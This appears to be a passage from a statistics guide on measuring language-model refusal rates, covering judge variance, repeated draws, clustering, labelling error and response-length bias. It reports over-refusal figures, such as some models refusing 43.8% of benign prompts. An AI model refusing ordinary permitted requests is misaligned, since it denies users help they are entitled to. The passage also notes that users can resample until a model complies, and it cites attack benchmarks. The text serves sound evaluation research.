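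Some of the change in the table may come from the judges. Two of the three judges were unavailable for the second test, so Weidener and colleagues replaced them. One replacement labelled 58% of the responses it was given "non-responsive", including long technical answers, and the team stopped counting that label as a refusal. If they had kept it, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt would have been 93.3% instead of 15.0%. The change of judges matters less for the Claude models, because most of their refusals came from a filter that acted before any response reached a judge.

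### How far a judge can move it

Larsen had two judges label the same 35,040 responses to harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 86.9% of them refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 80.3%. More prompts would not have closed this 6.6-point gap, and an evaluator using only one judge would not have known about it.

Messing measured how much judges contribute to the variance of the average rating on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which paid his salary for the work. Four models responded to 36 prompts, and three judges rated 141 responses as safe or unsafe using five versions of the judging prompt. He divided the variance among its sources.

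| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the judging prompt | 12.4% |
| Wording of the judging prompt by itself | under 0.5% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. In this application and another on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

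Messing's general formula divides each source of variance by the number of units averaged over, so the variance between responses shrinks with more responses and the variance between judges shrinks with more judges. With a single judge, the variance between judges does not shrink and acts as *τ*². He projects that using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five versions and repeating every judgement eight times would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

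Three judges are too few to measure the variation between judges precisely. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the combined share ranged from 68% to 83%, so the conclusion that judges matter most does not depend on any one of them. A different panel could still give quite different percentages. He also treats the choice of judge as a deliberate decision and recommends that evaluators who don't average over several judges report how their results change with the judge.

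### Estimating *τ* from repeated draws

To estimate *τ*, an evaluator has to repeat the evaluation under different conditions. Suppose A refuses 18, 24 and 30 of 200 prompts in three draws, each with new prompts, a new neutral system prompt and a different judge. The rates are 9%, 12% and 15%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their variance, 9, estimates *σ*²/*n* + *τ*² in squared percentage points. Subtracting the binomial part, 5.28, leaves 3.72, and its square root, 1.9 points, is the estimate of *τ*. If the difference is negative, the estimate is zero.

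Three draws give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the rates follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 19 points. The binomial standard error is 2.3 points, so sampling error alone could explain the differences between these three rates.

The interval for A's average refusal rate is wide for the same reason. The standard error of the average is 3/√3, or 1.73 points. The t-interval's multiplier for three draws is 4.30, so the interval runs from 4.5% to 19.5%. Pooling the 600 responses and ignoring which draw each came from would give a Wilson interval of 9.6% to 14.8%. The multiplier falls to 2.78 with five draws and 2.26 with ten.

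Spreading a fixed number of prompts over more draws is therefore better than making each draw larger. If *τ* is 2 points, 2,000 prompts in a single draw give a standard error of 2.1 points, while ten draws of 200 prompts give just under 1 point. The second design does need ten system prompts and ten judges.

Evaluators often reuse the same prompts in every draw. The variation between prompts then cancels when they compare draws, so they should subtract only the variance due to response randomness. For system A this is 0.5 squared points instead of 5.28, which makes *τ* much easier to detect. But a t-interval calculated from these rates applies only to the prompts used. To make a claim about similar prompts, evaluators have to add back the variance across prompts, which for system A is 0.0956/200 no matter how many times they reuse the same prompts.

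Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran one condition of their experiment five times on 100 harmful prompts before starting the main work. The refusal rate had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. With only five runs, the 95% interval for that standard deviation is about 0.7 to 3.2 points, again assuming a normal distribution. The standard deviation reflects only what differed between the runs, so it doesn't measure how much the rate would change with another judge or another set of prompts.

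The evaluator also has to decide what to change between draws. If everything changes at once, as in the example, the evaluator can measure the total variation but not its sources. Changing one condition at a time identifies the source but can miss combinations, such as a judge that is strict only with one version of the judging prompt. Messing recommends a small pilot that combines every judge with every version, so that the analyst can estimate both the separate effects and their combinations.

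One unsuitable condition can dominate the result. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between four versions of the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance. He excluded a fifth version because it did not measure the same thing. It mistakenly omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they gave one. Including that version and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Whether a condition measures the same thing is also the right test for including a system prompt or a judge.

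### When a paired comparison cancels the shift

Systems A and B answered the same prompts under the same conditions, but an effect peculiar to that run cancels out of the gap between their refusal rates only if it shifts both rates by the same number of percentage points. If the rates are 12% and 7%, a judge that adds 3 points to each leaves the gap at 5 points, but one that doubles them to 24% and 14% widens it to 10.

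If the shifts in the two systems have standard deviations *τ*<sub>A</sub> and *τ*<sub>B</sub> and a correlation of *r*, the gap has a between-draw variance of

*τ*<sub>A</sub>² + *τ*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*rτ*<sub>A</sub>*τ*<sub>B</sub>.

If both standard deviations are 2 points and the correlation is 1, the between-draw variance of the gap is zero, and the paired Wald interval stays at 0.9 to 9.1 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the between-draw standard deviation of the gap is 2 points, which raises the gap's standard error from 2.1 to 2.9 points. The interval widens to −0.7 to 10.7 points, so the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

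The system prompts in RefusalBench changed some models' refusal rates far more than others'. Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate was 80 percentage points higher than Nova Pro's with the original system prompt, but 6 points lower with the instruction to refuse when in doubt. Every model answered the same 36 prompts, but this pairing controls only for differences in those prompts. An evaluator who used only one of the two system prompts could not have discovered the reversal.

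The evaluator does not need to estimate *r* separately. Running both systems in every draw gives one gap per draw, and the standard deviation of these gaps already reflects how much of the variation cancels between the systems. The evaluator then computes the t-interval as before, using the gaps instead of the rates.

Running conditions at the same time can also cancel the effect of changes in how a company serves a model, if those changes affect all the conditions equally. Yang and Wang found that rejection rates for their impossible engineering designs differed between test sessions several days apart, and they could not rule out such changes as the cause. They therefore based their conclusions about answer formats on tests they had started together.

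### Clustering by prompt or by model

Weidener and colleagues also asked whether Anthropic's models refuse more than other companies' models. They analysed 12,684 responses from 18 models, four of them from Anthropic. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, they found that the odds of refusal (the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing) were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval for this odds ratio depends heavily on how the analyst groups the responses.

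| Responses grouped by | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 21.03 | 14.58 to 30.34 |
| Model | 21.03 | 5.70 to 77.55 |

On a logarithmic scale, which analysts usually use for these intervals, the wider interval is about 3.6 times as wide as the narrower one. Adding prompts does not add companies or models to compare, because the company behind a model is the same for every prompt. For a claim about Anthropic's models in general, each model is in effect one observation. Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval "the honest answer", and in a separate analysis they found that refusals varied about three times as much between models as between prompts. The narrower interval suits a claim about only these 18 models.

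Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because it relies on only four Anthropic models, which are not very independent of each other. Three of them had overall refusal rates between 74.6% and 75.0%, and 99.8% of all the Anthropic refusals received the same reason label. Weidener and colleagues suggest that a shared filter in Anthropic's service may be responsible, so they interpret the odds ratio as describing access through Anthropic's API rather than the trained models. If one filter produced most of the refusals, the four models provide little more evidence than one.

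Among the models tested, Anthropic's still clearly refused more of the benign prompts (43.8%) than the others did (12.9%). The study gives much less information about how a future Anthropic model would behave.

### Stable rates with changing verdicts

Studies that repeat the same prompts often find that many individual verdicts change, while others find that the overall rate hardly changes. Larsen tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed fixes the random choices made while generating text). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses.

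In these percentages, a flip is any change among the judge's three labels, including a change from a full refusal to a partial one. A prompt counts as unstable if even one response in 20 differs, so the share of unstable prompts would rise with more repeats. The figures also combine the effects of seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% of prompts changed label at a temperature of 0 and 19.6% at 1.

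Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeated 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models. The study counted any unsafe or incoherent response as a failure. Between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, the failure rate stayed broadly stable for three models but fell from about 8% to about 3% for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B.

Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only three times hides failures, and three tests do undercount the prompts that ever fail. A prompt with a 5% chance of failure will fail at least once in 14% of tests with three responses and in over 99% of tests with 100. But the expected average failure rate is the same with three responses as with 100. Gemma 3N scored 0.978 with three responses per prompt, while its labels from the test with 100 imply a score of about 0.88 on the same scale. Extra repeats cannot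 explain this difference and chance is unlikely to, so some other condition probably changed between the runs.

The serving software can also change verdicts. It often processes several requests in a batch, which can slightly alter the arithmetic and therefore the text. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar) reports that 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch. Closer checking showed that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real, for a corrected rate of 0.16%. In a separate test of 55 cases selected because their labels had changed, 22 changed again with the standard software, and none changed when the calculations no longer depended on the batch.

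A change rate of 0.16% can move a refusal rate by at most 0.16 percentage points, even if every change goes in the same direction. Kadadekar also tested whether the mix of requests in a batch affected the overall results, and found no effect. That test was sensitive only to differences of about 4.7 points, so it could easily have missed a 2-point shift.

Repeat tests by Yang and Wang had similar results. Claude Opus 5 first rejected 1 of 20 impossible beam designs, for a Wilson interval of 0.9% to 23.6%. In a second run on the same designs, it rejected 3 (15%), which is well inside that interval, although at least two verdicts had changed. In a third run it rejected none, which is just below the lower limit. On 18 impossible disk designs, rejections rose from 9 in the first run to 13 (72%) in a later one, just above the 71% upper limit of the first run's interval. Even if only four verdicts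 changed, all towards rejection, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125.

Verdicts can change without moving the refusal rate because the rate depends only on the net number of changes. If 20 of 200 prompts change label, the rate moves by 10 points if they all become refusals and stays the same if ten change in each direction. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the change in the rate is √20/200, or 2.2 points. If a quarter of Larsen's 876 prompts had a 50% chance of refusal on every try and the rest never changed, the overall rate would still vary by only about 0.8 points from one run to the next.

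Independent changes like these belong to *σ*², so the within-draw interval already allows for them. A condition adds to *τ*² when it shifts many prompts in the same direction. Both occur in Weidener and colleagues' comparison of successive Claude Opus versions on 703 matched responses. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, three labels changed from answer to refusal and three changed the other way, and both versions refused 75.0% of the time. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 112 labels changed to refusal and one changed to an answer, and the refusal rate rose to 90.9%. An evaluator who had estimated *τ* from the first two versions would have put it close to zero and would not have anticipated the shift in 4.7.

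A repeat test that lands inside the first Wilson interval is weak evidence that *τ* is small, because the interval is wide mainly to allow for a different choice of prompts, and the repeat uses the same prompts. If system A had a *τ* of 2 points, a repeat on the same 200 prompts would still give a refusal rate between 8.2% and 17.2% roughly 85% of the time. To detect a shift of this size, the evaluator can compare the two sets of labels prompt by prompt and check whether the changes mostly go one way.

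Changes that cancel out in the overall refusal rate can still matter for safety because, as Larsen notes, someone seeking harmful help could keep asking until the model complies. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

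## Errors in labelling refusals, and the part played by response length

So far we have assumed that the judge labelled the responses of systems A and B correctly. A alone refused 14 prompts and B alone refused 4, which gives an exact p-value of 0.031. If two of A's 14 refusals were really answers that the judge misread, the split would be 12 to 4 and the p-value 0.077. Adding more prompts would not help if the judge kept misreading A's responses more often than B's, which could easily happen if A writes longer answers.

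### What counts as a refusal

People agree more about outright refusals than about partial ones. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025), two people sorted 500 responses to toxic requests into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. Agreement was 97% for refusals but only 49% for partial refusals, which the paper defines as responses that carry out the request but add a disclaimer, an ethical caution or some element of refusal.

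The table shows how a simple phrase search labels some harder responses. The search comes from *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models against malicious fine-tuning. It counts a response as a refusal if "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to" appears anywhere in the text.

| Response | Label from the phrase search | Did the user get the help requested? |
|---|---|---|
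| An apology followed by complete instructions | Refusal | Yes |
| A long answer that withholds the one thing asked for | Answer, unless a listed phrase happens to appear | No |
| An empty reply | Answer | No |
| "Please provide the text you want me to classify" | Answer | Not yet |

Written rules can settle such cases, but the rules differ between studies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a vague deflection with no substance as a refusal, along with an on-topic reply to a harmful request that leaves out the usable details. It counts a request for missing information as ambiguous. In their guide for annotators, Khorramrouz and Levy label one reply a partial refusal because it offers general steps and warns against stereotypes to a user who wanted an infographic on how Pakistanis harm the US economy. Under the rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, that reply would probably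 be a full refusal, so the two studies could report different refusal rates for identical responses.

Some models avoid a question without any refusal wording. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples of Chinese models responding to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, omitting information or repeating the state's account. Its judge uses a list of twelve kinds of refusal. A judge that sees only the response can't always tell whether the model withheld a fact or didn't know it. With a third label, such as Dahir's "unclear", the judge doesn't have to choose.

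The definition of a refusal can determine the result of a comparison. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about people with mental health conditions in everyday situations, and described the people as either American or North Korean. The models refused 43 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 180 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. But they opened 28 of their answers about Americans with a disclaimer about being an AI, and only 8 of their answers about North Koreans. Counting those answers as refusals would give nearly equal totals, 51 for North Koreans and 48 for Americans. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for responses that disclaim and then answer.

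The most useful definition of a refusal for measuring refusal rates is based on what the user received. An apology followed by full help counts as an answer. A long reply that withholds the one thing requested counts as a refusal, provided the model could evidently have supplied it. An empty reply counts as a refusal if the provider blocked the response, but if a network fault caused it, the evaluator should rerun the prompt.

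### Phrase searches, classifiers, language models and people

Phrase matching takes very little computation and always gives the same result, but its reported accuracy varies between studies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the authors labelled responses to the 450 XSTest prompts. Phrase matching agreed with their consensus on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect refusals and harmful content, on 96.3%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching on XSTest by citing earlier work in which its labels were close to those of three annotators. But in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of requests to design toxins, phrase matching detected only 56.4% of the refusals in a sample of 200 hand-labelled responses. Phrase matching works well when models refuse in stock phrases, so its accuracy on one set of models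 and prompts does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and don't depend on a fixed list of phrases. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that public classifiers, trained on generic data, may fail to recognise how a particular application refuses, and that developers may need to fine-tune their own.

A language-model judge can follow instructions written for the task. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited people's posts, and an edited post may argue against engaging with someone. Keyword matching could count that argument as a refusal by the model. The researchers told their judge to ignore what the post said, and found that this judge worked better than keyword matching. They sampled the judge twice per response and recorded a refusal if either verdict was "yes". This catches more refusals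 but also produces more false alarms. If each verdict had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 5.9%.

Human labels are the usual standard for checking the other judges, although the low agreement on partial refusals shows that they contain errors too. Human labelling is also too slow for large studies. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) covers about 215,000 responses, and its main judge is a list of 30 phrases.

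A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to label answers as refusals or refusals as answers. WildGuard disagreed with the human consensus on about 17 of 450 responses. If models had answered all 250 safe prompts in XSTest and refused the rest, and all 17 errors were answers labelled as refusals, WildGuard would have mislabelled 7% of the answers. If all 17 were missed refusals, it would have mislabelled none of the answers. This difference is large compared with the over-refusal rates evaluators usually want to measure.

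### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe a judge's errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels refusals, and specificity is the share of true answers that it labels answers. The observed refusal rate combines the refusals the judge catches with the answers it mislabels:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

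On the 200 hand-labelled responses from *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, phrase matching had a sensitivity of 56.4% and a specificity of 96.2%. A language model fine-tuned as the judge for SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 87.7%. The table shows the refusal rates each method would produce if these figures held everywhere.

| True refusal rate | Phrase matching reports | SORRY-Bench judge reports |
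|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 52% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% |

Phrase matching misses almost half of all refusals, but it gives the better estimate when the true refusal rate is 5%. At that rate, 95% of responses are answers, so the estimate depends mainly on specificity. When measuring over-refusal, the errors that matter most are therefore answers that the judge mistakes for refusals. Missed refusals matter more on harmful prompts, where most responses are refusals.

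### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be rearranged to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J for the judge. If the judge guesses at random, J is zero and no correction can recover the true rate.

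Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.94, and labels 149 of 1,000 responses as refusals. The corrected rate is 0.089/0.89, or 10%. The uncorrected Wilson interval, 12.8% to 17.2%, does not contain this value.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.89 magnifies the sampling error, and the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of hand-labelled responses. Let *q* be the observed rate, *p* the corrected rate and *n* the number of prompts, and write Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. If people labelled *m*₁ true refusals and *m*₀ true answers to check the judge, then approximately

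variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The standard error of the observed 14.9% is 1.1 percentage points. After the correction, it would be 1.3 points if the judge's error rates were known exactly, but it is 2.7 points if they are estimated from 100 refusals and 100 answers, which gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because its term has a weight of 0.81 in the variance, compared with 0.01 for the sensitivity term. Checking 400 answers instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points, while checking more refusals would hardly change it.

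The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rate in the evaluation as in the hand-labelled sample. This assumption failed badly in the toxin study. The study's percentages fit a sample of 94 refusals and 106 answers, with the SORRY-Bench judge mislabelling 13 of the answers (12.3%) as refusals. At that rate, a model that never refused would appear to refuse 12% of the time. The same judge labelled refusals in the main test of 631 prompts, where the refusal rate was 6.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. From these figures, the correction would put Gemini's true refusal rate at about −7%.

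Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the Wilson interval for 13 errors in 106 answers is 7% to 20%. The judge must have been much more accurate on these models' answers than on those in the sample, perhaps because the sample contained more borderline responses. An evaluator therefore needs to hand-label a random sample of each system's responses to correct its rate.

### When the errors differ between systems

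If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems, its errors shrink the expected gap in refusal rates but cannot create one. The expected gap is the true gap multiplied by the judge's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a J of 0.89, true refusal rates of 12% and 7% would produce an expected gap of 4.45 percentage points instead of 5.

Differential labelling error occurs when the judge's error rates differ between systems. It can make measured refusal rates differ even when the true rates are equal. Suppose two systems each refuse 10% of prompts, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.99 for the first and 0.94 for the second. The expected measured refusal rates are then 10.4% and 14.9%.

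| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals the judge catches | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Answers it labels refusals | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Observed refusal rate | 10.4% | 14.9% |
| Wilson interval with 1,000 prompts | 8.7% to 12.4% | 12.8% to 17.2% |

The intervals do not overlap, and a larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain. Giving both systems the same prompts does not remove it either, because the judge's errors depend on the responses.

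In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the automated and human labels from published safety results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

| Source of labels | o1 responded safely | Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded safely | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
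| People | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The automated judge underestimated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by only 4.5, so most of the apparent gap between them came from labelling errors. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues had to read them off a chart. Their tests also treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. Neither problem affects the main finding that the gap shrinks from almost 9 points to 2 when people do the labelling.

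Beyer and colleagues also ran two widely used judges on 5.3 million responses to attacks designed to make models comply with harmful requests. The gap between the two judges' attack success rates varied greatly between models, reaching 24%. They had no human labels for these responses, so the comparison shows that at least one judge favours some models, but not which judge. The direction of a disagreement can also change from model to model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did in fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma. The classifier found more (3.2% against 0.4%) in the base model, which had no training in following instructions and rarely used stock refusals.

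Some study designs make labelling errors likely to differ between models. Khorramrouz and Levy removed obvious refusals with a phrase list for each model, then had each model classify its own remaining responses. Any difference in how strictly the models classify responses would then appear as a difference in refusal rates.

A single punctuation mark can distort a comparison of refusal rates. In a second test by Kashif and colleagues, which asked what action to take in areas such as housing assistance, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. In 20 of the refusals about North Koreans, the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the original search missed because it looked only for a straight one. Before the researchers fixed this, the search found 66% of the refusals about North Koreans and 100% of those about Americans, so the ratio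 of refusal rates was 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Labelling errors could also account for the whole difference between systems A and B. If each truly refused 14 of the 200 prompts and the judge mistook 10 of A's 186 answers for refusals, A's measured refusal rate would rise from 7% to the observed 12%. The evaluator can check this by reading the 38 responses labelled refusals, without knowing which system wrote each. Missed refusals are harder to find because they are scattered among the 362 responses labelled answers. If a random sample of 100 of these contained no refusals, the Wilson upper limit for the proportion missed would still be 3.7%, which is large compared with B's refusal rate of 7%.

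### Longer answers give a phrase search more to match

Suppose every 100 words of an ordinary answer have a 1% chance of containing a listed phrase by accident. A 600-word answer then has a 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, chance of a false match. The phrase search would therefore have a specificity of 0.99 for a system that writes 100-word answers and 0.94 for one that writes 600-word answers. These are the values in the example above, where two systems with the same true refusal rate appeared to differ by 4.5 points.

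The frequency of accidental matches depends on the list of phrases. A search for "it is not" or "cannot" will find many ordinary sentences, such as an explanation that a program cannot open a file. Kashif and colleagues used only "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", along with a minimum length, and still found false matches. In their first test, the search flagged 67 responses. All 54 that began with a listed phrase were real refusals, but 4 of the 13 with the phrase later in the text were substantive answers of 495 to 1,353 characters. All four were about North Koreans, and two were from Llama, which raised Llama's ratio of refusal rates from 2.15 to 2.25. The bias was small here because the list was strict and the 300-token limit kept answers fairly short.

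Length can also raise the sensitivity of a phrase search, because a long refusal has more chances to include a listed phrase. Khorramrouz and Levy found that refusals on prompts about gender, religion and nationality averaged 13 to 16 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B and 105 to 123 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o's refusals averaged 20 tokens on prompts about nationality but 111 on prompts about gender. The sensitivity of a phrase search may therefore differ between systems, or between topics within one system.

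Both effects raise the observed refusal rate of the wordier system. On benign prompts, the false matches matter more, since most responses are answers.

### Very short replies

Some phrase searches also count any reply below a minimum length as a refusal, to catch empty or evasive replies. If an evaluator uses a 50-character minimum and asks how to stop a Python process, the correct reply "Press Ctrl+C." counts as a refusal. A concise system would appear to over-refuse, which is the opposite of the bias from accidental matches.

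The effect of a minimum length depends on the threshold and the task. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction*, the minimum is only 10 characters, so it affects little beyond empty replies and one-word answers. Kashif and colleagues used 50 characters but applied the rule only to written explanations, since a valid rating on their numerical scale was a single character. The rule made no difference to their results because every response it flagged also contained a refusal phrase.

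The judge in the jailbreak study also counts provider blocks and API errors as refusals. A block denies the user an answer, but an error may have nothing to do with the prompt. If 2% of requests fail during one system's run, counting those errors as refusals adds almost 2 percentage points to that system's refusal rate on benign prompts.

### Responses cut off by a token limit

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can generate. A low limit can cut off a refusal that comes after a long introduction, making the response look like an answer. It can also cut off the help that follows an opening caution, making an answer look like a refusal. If hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, a model may reach it before writing anything visible, and a rule that labels responses below a minimum length as refusals would then count the empty reply as one.

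*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of attacks on language models. Earlier studies had counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases. *HarmBench* found that changing the number of generated tokens changed the measured success rate by up to 30%, so results from papers with different token limits were not comparable. It fixed the limit at 512 tokens and introduced a classifier less sensitive to the limit.

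The evaluation used greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), so raising the length limit can extend a response but doesn't change its beginning. If the phrase search covers the whole response, the extra text can add matches but not remove them, so the number of apparent refusals can only rise or stay the same. A judge that assesses meaning could change its verdict in either direction.

Two years later, Beyer and colleagues found that the field still had no standard for length. Some evaluators fix how much text the model writes, while others fix how much the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete response, up to the point where the model ends its turn, because that is closest to what a user sees. A generous limit also avoids cutting off only the system that writes more.

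More recent evidence that truncation changes verdicts comes from a test of an AI dental hygiene coach. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares five judges' scores for 35 truncated and 365 complete responses. All five scored the truncated responses lower for following instructions, by between 0.17 (Granite 4.2) and 0.68 (Claude Sonnet 5.5). GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher for completeness, 0.81 against 0.78, which makes little sense for unfinished text. The researchers did not cut responses at random, so the truncated ones may have differed in other ways, and the scores measured quality rather than refusal. But the judges clearly differed in how they treated unfinished responses, so a refusal judge needs an explicit rule for them.

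### Whether judges react to length itself

Language-model judges might also treat two equally helpful responses differently because one is longer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this with 11 judges and human-written prompts on topics such as self-harm and misinformation, by rewriting responses to be longer without changing the meaning. In a separate test, they added an apology at the start, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content.

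They first asked each judge whether the original or the altered copy was safer. The right answer was always a tie. They then altered all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate against another model changed. The table gives the range across the 11 judges. Positive numbers mean the judges favoured the altered responses.

| Change to the response | Net preference over the original | Shift in win rate |
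|---|---|---|
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to +8 points | −2 to 0 points |
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 points | −8 to +15 points |

The judges reacted weakly, and mostly negatively, to length, but the apology often misled them. GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic copy safer, even though its content was the same. Command R had the opposite bias. In both tests, the apology could distort a comparison between a system that apologises often and one that rarely does.

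In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found stronger reactions to length when five models judged which of two responses was better. In 50 pairs, one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12, a net difference of six pairs that may be chance.

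Another 25 pairs set a complete response against a truncated one, and all five judges chose the complete response between 88% and 100% of the time. They could therefore recognise when the extra text contained something useful, although three of them also rewarded padding. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content. If one system writes longer and more heavily formatted responses, an apparent effect of length may be an effect of formatting.

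The two studies are compatible, because a judge may prefer longer responses when asked about quality and ignore length when asked about safety. But neither study had judges decide whether a single response was a refusal, so neither gives an error rate for refusal labels. Both tested older judges, and the results varied so much between judges that evaluators should test the one they plan to use.

Longer responses often contain more disclaimers, warnings and suggestions to consult a professional, which a judge may count as signs of refusal. The best evidence for this comes from Khorramrouz and Levy, who compared their automated labels with those of two human annotators. The automated labels agreed with each annotator's labels 92% of the time, mostly because 86% of the responses were plain refusals. The automated method found only 42% of the partial refusals. It also often labelled compliant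 responses as partial refusals, because the models counted passages as elements of refusal that the annotators did not.

Mislabelling a full answer as a partial refusal because it includes a warning has little effect on a rate that counts only full refusals. If partial refusals count too, a system that adds warnings to its full answers could appear to refuse far more often than one that gives the same help in two sentences.

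## Ways to control for response length

If system A writes much longer answers than system B, a 5-point gap between their refusal rates might come partly from a judge that misclassifies long answers as refusals. A verbosity control is any part of a study's design or analysis that keeps differences in length from being counted as differences in refusal. Some common controls do this, but others remove real refusals from the comparison or create a false difference.

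### The argument for a control

The argument for using a particular control has three premises:

1. The systems' responses differ in length.
2. Length changes the judge's label even when the systems behave in the same way.
3. The control removes this effect of length and nothing else.

An evaluator can count words to check whether response lengths differ. *MemeEconomy* (2026), for example, found that AI agents acknowledged harm less often when their prompt put them in a desperate situation. This might have happened because the agents wrote less, so the researchers compared the average length of the relevant text in five models. They rejected that explanation because the length did not differ significantly between the desperate and normal conditions.

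Average length is a weaker check for refusals. A system that answers every prompt in 220 words has the same average as one that refuses half of them in 40 words and answers the rest in 400.

The effect of response length on the label depends on the judge. A phrase search is more likely to find an accidental match in a longer answer, while the effect of length varies among language-model judges. Evaluators don't need to control for length if it doesn't affect their judge's labels, even when one system's responses are much longer.

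Even when length affects the judge, a control is sound only if it preserves real differences in refusal. Many controls don't, because whether a system refuses largely determines how long its response is.

### Why adjusting for observed length fails

An evaluator can control for length by comparing only responses of similar length or by including length in a regression. Both methods suit a variable that is settled before treatment begins, such as a patient's age in a medical trial. But a response is usually short because the system refused, so holding length constant also holds constant part of the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

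Suppose that every refusal in the running example has about 40 words, every answer has about 400, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Length of response | A refused | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | 24 of 24 | 14 of 14 |
| Over 100 words | 0 of 176 | 0 of 186 |

The two systems have the same refusal rate within each row, so a comparison at equal length shows no difference. Yet A refused ten more prompts than B. Those ten refusals appear only as a larger number of short responses, which the comparison does not take into account.

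A regression has the same problem. If the outcome is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and every refusal has 40 words and every answer has 400, then the outcome equals (400 − length)/360 for every response. A linear regression on system and length therefore fits perfectly using length alone, and the estimated effect of the system is exactly zero.

Analysts more often use logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes:

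log-odds of refusal = *α* + *β* × system + *γ* × length.

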